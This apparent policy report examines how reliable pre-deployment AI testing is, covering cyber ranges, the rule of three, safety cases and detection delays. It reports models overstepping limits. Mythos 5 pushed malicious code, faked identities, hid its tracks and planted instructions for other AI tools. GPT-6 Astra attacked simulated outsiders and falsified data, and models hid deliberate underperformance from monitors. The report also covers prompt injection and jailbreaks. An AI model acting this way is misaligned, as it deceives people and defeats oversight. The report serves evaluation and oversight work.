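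These results are more recent than the novice trial's and suggest that the model is more useful, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's exercise covered planning and analysis, and its figures for working without the model are estimates by graders and participants. Such estimates could easily overstate the model's benefit, because in Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI consistently thought it would have helped them more than it seems to have helped those who had it.

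Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of the documents that developers publish with their models, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but he objected to how Anthropic decides. In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately better than the last one, and then makes an intuitive judgement. He wanted to know what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold these models back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

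His worry makes sense if failing at one part of the project means failing at all of it. Suppose a project has five stages, and the model's users have a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. They succeed overall about 3% of the time. If the next model raises the four easy stages to 95%, the overall rate rises to about 4%, and progress looks gradual. If someone then raises the fifth stage to 50%, the overall rate jumps to about 41%. Testers could predict that jump only if they measured each stage separately and knew which one was the bottleneck. Anthropic's feasibility scores and its remarks about poor judgement identify a likely bottleneck, but they don't show how close anyone is to removing it.

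### What officials expected of AI-assisted hacking

Biological attacks are so rare that governments can hardly check a forecast against them, but cyberattacks happen every day. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecasts the cyber threat and helps respond to attacks.

In an assessment covering the years to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of attack. It expected most groups to reuse commercial and open-source models, and only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in the near term. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, told organisations in spring 2026 to prepare for a rush of software updates as AI uncovered hidden flaws. By then,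 a model had completed UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones for the first time. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes GCHQ, warned that AI would transform hacking within months.

By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

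*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software frameworks that let AI agents carry out attacks. Security professionals had originally designed these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from failures and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

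So officials were right about the direction and the kind of attack, and the NCSC was right that most attackers would rely on models already available to them. The timing also fits the Five Eyes warning, though "months" and "transform" are loose enough to fit many outcomes. Nobody can check the forecasts against the size of the rise, because neither they nor the November statement gave a number. It is also unclear how many of these attacks would have happened anyway, since criminals may have switched to AI for work they used to do by hand. A useful baseline is the number of nationally significant incidents the NCSC handles. Horne told a conference earlier in 2026 that it was four a week, roughly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). A government that published this figure regularly could see whether AI was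 increasing serious harm or only the number of attempts.

It is also hard to give model tests much of the credit for the prediction. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that the agency's assessments also draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic research. An experienced analyst might have predicted more attacks of the usual kind without seeing any test scores.

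### A hardened test network and careless targets

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from the hardest cyber range AISI had built. Unlike AISI's previous ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in for the model to find, and its security controls were stronger. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the attempts that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

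The institute had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. Both models also built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

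Testers learned a lot about the models' ability from this, but much less about defences. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the range had no security team watching it, no real users and no cloud systems, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI said the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards, but it cautioned against concluding that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

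Zero Energy tests whether a model can get into a fairly well-defended network chosen by AISI. The attacks reported in November depended on something rather different, because real attackers can try thousands of organisations and keep the ones that left a key exposed or an old system unpatched. A model that fails Zero Energy every time could still be very useful for that. Even a demanding test can miss this common route to harm because the testers, not the attackers, choose the target.

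It is also uncertain whether defenders can keep up. The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, at least for now. In its November annual report, the agency argued that defenders keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems, provided they invest in using that advantage. These views are compatible if the advantage takes time to build, but no pre-release test of a model could establish how long that will take.

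Data on actual misuse can supply part of the missing evidence. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the users had used AI for all 14 broad tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, from scouting a target to the final damage. This is direct evidence about who gets access and what they do with it. However, the sample is not representative, because Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail to classify and may never have caught the most careful criminals.

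### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between tests and reality the **evaluation gap**. They write in one passage that results before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, and in another that tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

Tests can overstate or understate the danger, so a regulator can't simply mark every score down and treat a low one as safe. The novice trial is an example of overstatement, since models that beat experts on tests gave beginners modest help at best. But cyber tests can understate the danger. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a floor, and the score leaves out the careless targets that make real hacking easier. A government therefore needs to learn how far, and in which direction, scores miss the actual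 danger for each kind of harm. It can do so only by comparing predictions with what happened.

### Keeping score

Such a comparison requires forecasts that could prove wrong. Before a model's release, an institute would write down a specific event, its probability, a deadline and the source it will use to check whether the event happened. After the deadline, it would publish the result, including its mistakes. One standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

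A useful record of forecasts would take a while to build. Suppose an institute gives events an 80% chance when they happen only 60% of the time. In a set of ten such forecasts, there is still about a 17% chance that eight or more of the events happen, which would make the institute look well calibrated by luck. Its forecasts would also have to be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that last year's rate of incidents will continue.

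A forecast of harm can also turn out wrong because people heeded it. If the NCSC predicts a wave of attacks and organisations hurry to patch their systems, the attacks may never come. Institutes could partly avoid this problem by forecasting the earlier links too, as Hong and colleagues did. Before their trial's results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The forecasters had overestimated both the novices and the models, and readers of their next predictions can take that into account.

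Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart appears to publish a record of this kind. The NCSC comes closer, because it attaches standard probability terms to some dated predictions. It says criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use that term for a chance of about 80% to 90%, so the public could score the forecast if the NCSC defined "AI-powered". UK AISI could start with its own tests. Nobody can score an expectation that Zero Energy would last "a lot longer", but if staff had written down an 80% chance that it would last six months, they would now have a Brier score of 0.64 and a reason to adjust their forecast for the next range.

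## What a clean test result shows

Testers learn more from a failure than from a clean run. If a model breaks into a computer that its instructions put off limits, they know that it can do this and sometimes will, at least under the conditions of the test, whereas a clean run shows only that it left the computer alone that time. No number of clean runs can prove that the danger doesn't exist, but they can put an upper limit on how often the failure happens.

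### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fixed share *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it behaves well in one run is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it behaves well in all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen *n* clean runs can ask how high *p* could be before such a record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

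(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, they would see 300 clean runs only about one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that the model is safe, which by Bayes' rule also depends on what the testers believed before the tests.

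| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.4% | 88.5% | $1,220 |
| 300 | 1% | 74% | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | $30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | Almost none | $30 million |

The costs are based on the average price of a large-budget attempt in UK AISI's cyber tests of March 2026. A big developer could afford to run the tests in the last row, but a public institute with a few weeks before release probably could not. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product, because a model that carried out ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

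Aircraft engineers ran into this limit long before anyone tested a frontier model. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered programs that must almost never fail. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

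Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a disaster would require every version to fail at once. Butler and Finelli objected that the calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and that nobody can establish this by experiment when failures are so rare. The same doubt applies to two testing institutes that share their methods.

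In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. They also considered other evidence, such as how carefully the programmers had worked and how similar programs had performed, but thought it added far too little to justify claims of one failure in a billion hours.

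Nobody expects a chatbot to meet the standard for flight controls, and most chatbot failures do much less damage than a plane crash. This limit of testing matters for harms so severe that even one occurrence is too many. Tests cannot rule out such harms, so a government that waits for them to do so before regulating will not get the evidence it wants.

### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of what the model will encounter after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the models should not look. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

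UK AISI gave Astra different hacking tasks, in a simulation where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This test and OpenAI's were meant to measure much the same tendency, but they ranked the two models in opposite orders, and Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's. OpenAI warns that the zero in its test does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

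Attackers deliberately break the assumption by searching for weak spots that ordinary users find only by accident, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model will read. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 330 independent attempts, though real attackers learn from their failures and might need fewer. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had clearly improved, but neither test predicts what happens once somebody publishes an attack that works.

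The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *r* of them, the ceiling rises to 3/(*r* × *n*). OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level. If the monitor catches every such case, the true rate is probably below one in 18,000, but if it catches half, the ceiling doubles to one in 9,000.

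Testers can overlook even serious failures. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. The search had left out some records of tests with internet access. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in the omitted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as severe.

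### UK AISI's incident in July 2026

The unsanctioned actions that UK AISI recorded in July 2026 were common enough that a modest number of runs revealed them. The institute had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an old one. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

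AISI's *Incident Report* describes what the agent did to get its code accepted. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented identities to press one of them for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files through an online transfer service and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might read them. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

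| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 122 runs, 10 (8%) included at least one unsanctioned action. If someone read the records, the chance of missing a behaviour that common in 122 runs would be less than 1 in 20,000. A behaviour that occurred once in 1,000 runs would probably not have appeared.

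The clean record of the other five models is much weaker evidence than it looks. Each model had about nine runs, and one that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still produce nine clean runs about 12% of the time. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

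The conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had left internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. It had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders, because staff had not thought that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no legitimate solution existed. That probably encouraged the agent to try other approaches, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

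The incident proves that these models can deceive real people in pursuit of a goal unrelated to deception, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use.

### Simulating the incident

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested it for the same behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not affect any real system. The cyber classifiers were again off. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious contributions to simulated projects, created fake identities and made useful contributions to earn trust before trying to slip in harmful code.

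In OpenAI's tests, the model did this in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, the rate fell to 0.4%, or 2 runs in 500. The clear instruction removed most of the problem but made the rest much harder to find, because at a rate of 0.4%, a test of 122 runs would find no cases about 61% of the time. Constantin (2026) reports a much higher rate of 29.2% in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, perhaps because that figure covers a different mix of scenarios. The rate found in any such test depends heavily on the scenarios used.

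Astra often requested permission before acting, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also frequently considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted real mistakes in it, so it may have attacked because it recognized that nobody could get hurt.

Later work on Mythos 5 makes this excuse less convincing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It had also reasoned that they were in July, when the targets were real. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat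 bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that attacks because it thinks it is in a test may also mistake a real situation for a test.

### The risk that testing creates

Incidents in 2026 have weakened the usual case for testing before release, which is that nothing can go badly wrong because nobody depends on the model yet. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, an evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. According to eWeek, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in the test equipment and then broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a benchmark. A Meta model reached an outside service through a misconfiguration during testing by the security company Irregular.

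A regulator should weigh this risk against the benefit of a test. In the earlier worked example, the better test was worth 2.15 units to the cautious regulator, and a dangerous release would do 100 units of harm. If running the test had more than about a 2% chance of causing that much harm itself, the regulator would do better without it. None of the known incidents came close to that scale. But testers deliberately give the most capable models difficult goals, powerful tools and few safeguards, so the risk will probably grow as models improve.

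UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and begun checking past evaluations for behaviour it missed. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These precautions seem clearly right, but they make the tests less realistic and probably easier for a model to recognise as tests.

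### Why more runs are not enough

Running a test more times reduces only one part of the miss rate. It does not help when testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, when the model recognises the test and behaves differently, or when nobody thought to look for the danger.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the testers thought to look for this danger, an 80% chance that their methods would bring it out, a 90% chance that the model does not hide it, and a 99% chance that they do enough runs to see it. Multiplying these gives a 64% chance of catching the model and a 36% chance of missing it. Unlimited runs would lower the chance of a miss only to 35%. Most of the risk comes from the other three factors, though an official who reads that a model had no failures in 100,000 runs might reasonably think that the testers had been thorough.

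More test runs can reveal rare misbehavior, but a clean result may still be weak evidence if the model recognizes the test. In one simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs, the number Apollo used for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have missed this about 84% of the time. When the prompts explained the harm false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. But at the highest reasoning effort, it also expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

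Unforeseen dangers are the hardest to quantify because no tests for them exist yet. Test sets are based partly on what has already gone wrong. In July, UK AISI was measuring hacking ability, not whether models would deceive strangers. It discovered that behaviour through a general security alarm and wrote a test for it only afterwards. OpenAI likewise built its planted-flag test after the Hugging Face incident, along with another that measures whether a model will follow improper instructions left by other agents on a message board.

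Testers are more likely to find a danger they did not foresee if they read whole records and watch for anything odd, not only the behaviour they set out to measure. Open-ended tests also give models more room to do something unexpected. But the July incident arose from such a test, so the tests most likely to reveal an unforeseen danger are also among the most likely to cause harm.

### Arguments from inability

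Evaluators can answer much of this without running three million trials to count rare failures. If a model fails at tasks far easier than a serious attack, it cannot carry out the attack, however it behaves and whoever is using it, just as someone who cannot swim a length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. In November 2024 AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking.

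Repeated failure on one test task can support a very strong claim about a longer attack. Suppose the attack has six steps, each at least as hard as a test task that the model has failed 30 times out of 30. By the rule of three, the model's success rate on each step is below about 10%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all six is below one in a million. Supporting the same claim by testing the whole attack directly would take about three million runs, all of them failures.

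The conclusion depends on the number of attempts and the amount of expert help, both of which an attacker can change. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and gets ten attempts at each step, it gets through a given step 65% of the time and through all six nearly 8% of the time. If a human expert does three of the six steps, the model has a one in 1,000 chance of completing the other three with one attempt at each.

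Evaluators can allow for this with a **safety margin**, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load. They can test the model with more time, better tools and fewer safeguards than it is likely to have in a real attack. They can also raise the alarm when it passes tasks well short of the dangerous ones. A model that fails under these conditions will probably also fail with less help. UK AISI's permissive set-up in July followed this reasoning.

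No margin helps if the model is deliberately underperforming. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. These results don't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but they make a low score from a model like Astra less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

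### What happens when models pass the easier tasks

An argument from inability lasts only as long as there are easier tasks that the model fails, and fewer of these remain. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had largely stopped separating the leading models. In hacking, almost no such tasks are left. A year ago, UK AISI could have said that no model could finish its full network attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the Zero Energy range would have supported an argument from inability, but GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded there, so that argument no longer holds. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

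Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports perfect average scores in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in avoiding detection, and no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Gooding adds that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 harder challenges and none of the seven hardest. Those seven failures are weak evidence that such problems are beyond the model, because if the challenges were independent, a model that could solve a third of them would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

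Astra got further in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI gave it source code, research tools and up to 64 subagents working in parallel, and barred the supervising experts from offering ideas. Within 12 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take control of it from an ordinary user account. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and methods, so their results do not contradict each other. But Astra's failures in Irregular's tests did not show that it was unable to attack hardened systems, since it took control of at least one in OpenAI's tests.

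OpenAI no longer makes this argument about hacking. It concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, and that the company therefore had to prevent both criminal misuse and harmful actions by the model on its own. The argument still has some force in biology, where the plans that people make with Anthropic's models have so far scored poorly for feasibility. It also has some force for attacks on live networks with active defenders, but mostly because nobody has yet run a realistic test.

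### Safety cases

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm needs a broader argument. UK AISI defines a **safety case** as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model to the public will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. It then divides that claim into smaller ones about the model's abilities, safeguards and tendencies, and gives evidence for each. Inability can be one branch of the argument, and UK AISI presented its 2024 template for inability arguments this way. In May 2025 it published an example for safeguards against misuse.

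A safety case helps a regulator mainly by putting the assumptions in writing. A test report may state that the safeguards blocked every attack. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why the attacks resembled those that criminals would try, and what it will do if somebody finds a better one. An official can challenge these claims without repeating the tests. The stated setting also matters, because a safety case for a chatbot does not cover the same model with internet access and a company's passwords.

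Once developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm, the remaining arguments in a safety case rely on claims that testing supports poorly, such as that safeguards almost never fail or that the model almost never attacks outsiders. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These prompts defeat safeguards across many requests, so a safety case that relied on a clean safeguard test from the month before would have needed rewriting.

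Doubt about a safety case's argument also limits how much confidence the case can justify. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that one of its premises is false, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall chance is then about one in 500, or 2,000 times the stated figure. Better tests of the model would barely change this, so the regulator would gain more by paying people to look for a false premise.

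## Testing while models keep improving

A test result describes one model at one time, and the developer is usually training a better one before the result comes out. The danger that testers are trying to measure for governments therefore keeps rising, and testers can fall behind even when each test works well.

### How testers fall behind

Bova and colleagues built their detection model to study this problem. In it, *T* is the true danger level of the best AI systems, which rises over time and which nobody can observe. The tests have a sensitivity *r*(*y*) at each level of danger *y*, meaning the rate at which they detect a danger of that level in a system that has it. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected so far. The probability that this estimate is no higher than *y* is

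exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *T*

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *y* and the true level. The estimate stays at *y* or below only if every test in that range comes back negative, which becomes less likely as their total sensitivity grows. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the formula reduces to the *e*^(−*kd*) used earlier for a single system. The model leaves out false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

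When models keep improving, tests underestimate their danger, by an amount that settles at 1/*k* levels if the tests' sensitivity, *k*, is constant. Testers may also notice late, or never, that a system has crossed a danger threshold. Bova and colleagues illustrate this delay with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and danger that rises by one level per period. Tests with a sensitivity of about 2 detect the crossing half a period late on average. Tests with a sensitivity of about 0.5 detect it 1.5 periods late, and have a nearly one in ten chance of still not having detected it when the danger reaches 10.

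A constant shortfall does limited harm, because officials who knew its size could allow for it. The estimate becomes much more misleading when the tests thin out at the top of the scale. In another example, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators could not afford to write harder tests. The formula then gives these results:

| True danger level | Average estimate, stronger tests | Chance they have detected the crossing | Average estimate, weaker tests | Chance they have detected the crossing |
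|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0% | 3.2 | 0% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 86% | 4.1 | 39% |
| 8 | 5.8 | 89% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 91% | 5.4 | 59% |

Between levels 6 and 10, the danger rises by four levels, but the average estimate from the stronger tests rises by less than one. An official relying on that estimate would think progress had almost stopped. Bova and colleagues warn that when funding for tests has fallen, it is hard to tell whether a slowdown in measured danger is real. Correcting the estimate requires new tests because, under the model's assumptions, a test that has missed a danger once will keep missing it, even when it is rerun on each new system.

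UK AISI also has fewer cyber tasks left that challenge the models, but testers can at least tell from near-perfect scores that they need harder ones. A shortfall of the kind in the table is harder to notice because it looks like good news.

Bova and colleagues also considered how to spend a limited testing budget. Testers who concentrate on dangers just beyond their current estimate accumulate errors, because they use each estimate to choose where to look next. If they concentrate on a distant threshold instead, they learn little about how fast the danger is approaching it, so a government may have nothing ready when the alarm comes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two and starting early, since testers who start late must build the same tests in less time and with fewer past results to guide them. Even a well-funded institute needs time to build tests, as UK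 AISI did for Zero Energy.

Nobody has yet fitted the model to real data. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They also concede that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests do raise false alarms, and the worst dangers may come from a combination of abilities rather than a high level of one. So the model helps show how a shortfall develops, but a government can't use it to estimate the size of the present one.

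Testers can shorten the delay by reporting a suspicion before they have confirmed it. OpenAI first announced that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September 2026, after more evaluations, it said that the model had reached that threshold. A government that started preparing after the first announcement would gain time, though it would sometimes prepare for a danger that turned out not to exist.

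### How much models improve during a delay

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly test results go out of date. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the faster trend by leaving out each in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

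If ability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. For three delays that a government might face, this gives:

| Doubling time | 30-day review | Six-month study | Two-year legislative process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI, November 2025) | 1.09 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI, February 2026) | 1.16 times | 2.4 times | 34 times |
| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks) | 1.18 times | 2.7 times | 53 times |

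On the middle estimate, if the best models could reliably complete one-hour tasks at the start, they would be able to complete tasks of about 70 minutes after the review and nearly two and a half hours after the study. By the end of the legislative process, they would be able to complete 34-hour tasks, which is most of a working week.

These numbers extrapolate a past trend, and AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The two-year column is especially uncertain because a small error in the doubling time compounds over five doublings, and the trend covered less than two years when AISI measured it. Progress could also slow down, but the errors so far have been underestimates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend implied, and in May 2026 AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

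The table also compares models by the length of the tasks they complete, and a model that completes tasks 34 times as long is not 34 times as dangerous. AISI timed human experts on only some of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for models, and some that take people a long time are easy for models.

A 30-day review, the longest that the American order allows, is barely out of date when it ends, because 16% growth in that time is well within the error of most of these measurements. A six-month study is more of a problem, because the best models may be more than one doubling ahead of those it examined by the time it comes out. Its findings would still be true of the older models, which people might still be using, but a minister could easily mistake those findings for a description of current AI.

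Legislation takes too long for lawmakers to sensibly base it on a list of what models can do today. They could instead set out the kind of harm they want to prevent and let a regulator update the tests and thresholds. Britain's government published its conditions for legislating in February 2024, 34 months ago, so it has waited longer than the two years in the table.

### Abilities added after release

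Test results can also become outdated because a developer may keep training a model after it has been tested. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview between UK AISI's reports of April and May 2026. The newer version performed better, and AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require the release of a new model. An official who knew only the model's name could have relied on the April results after they were no longer accurate.

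Users can add abilities without changing the model, by giving it a larger computing budget or better tools. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A test without those tools might not have revealed this ability, and somebody will probably build better tools while the model is still in use.

Further training can also restore an ability that a developer tried to remove. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on chosen examples, might undo it. A tester could therefore correctly report on release day that such a model lacked a dangerous ability, and a user might later restore it.

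Repeating the tests at intervals deals with much of this problem for a closed model, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Before an open-weight model is released, testers have to allow for later improvements, but they cannot test it with tools that nobody has invented yet.

### Models that stay inside companies

Pre-deployment evaluation usually means testing a model before its release to customers, but companies use their models internally long before that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. During research, the company tries to contain its models in isolated environments. Once staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. It adds protections against misuse by the public last. A government test shortly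 before public release therefore comes near the end of this process, when much may already have gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. When the company gave a limited group of staff access under monitoring, the model took unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not detected. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

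OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers therefore need to combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. This resembles the beta testing that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that OpenAI chose the users, watched the results and decided when to continue. A regulator would have known about the trial only if OpenAI had told it.

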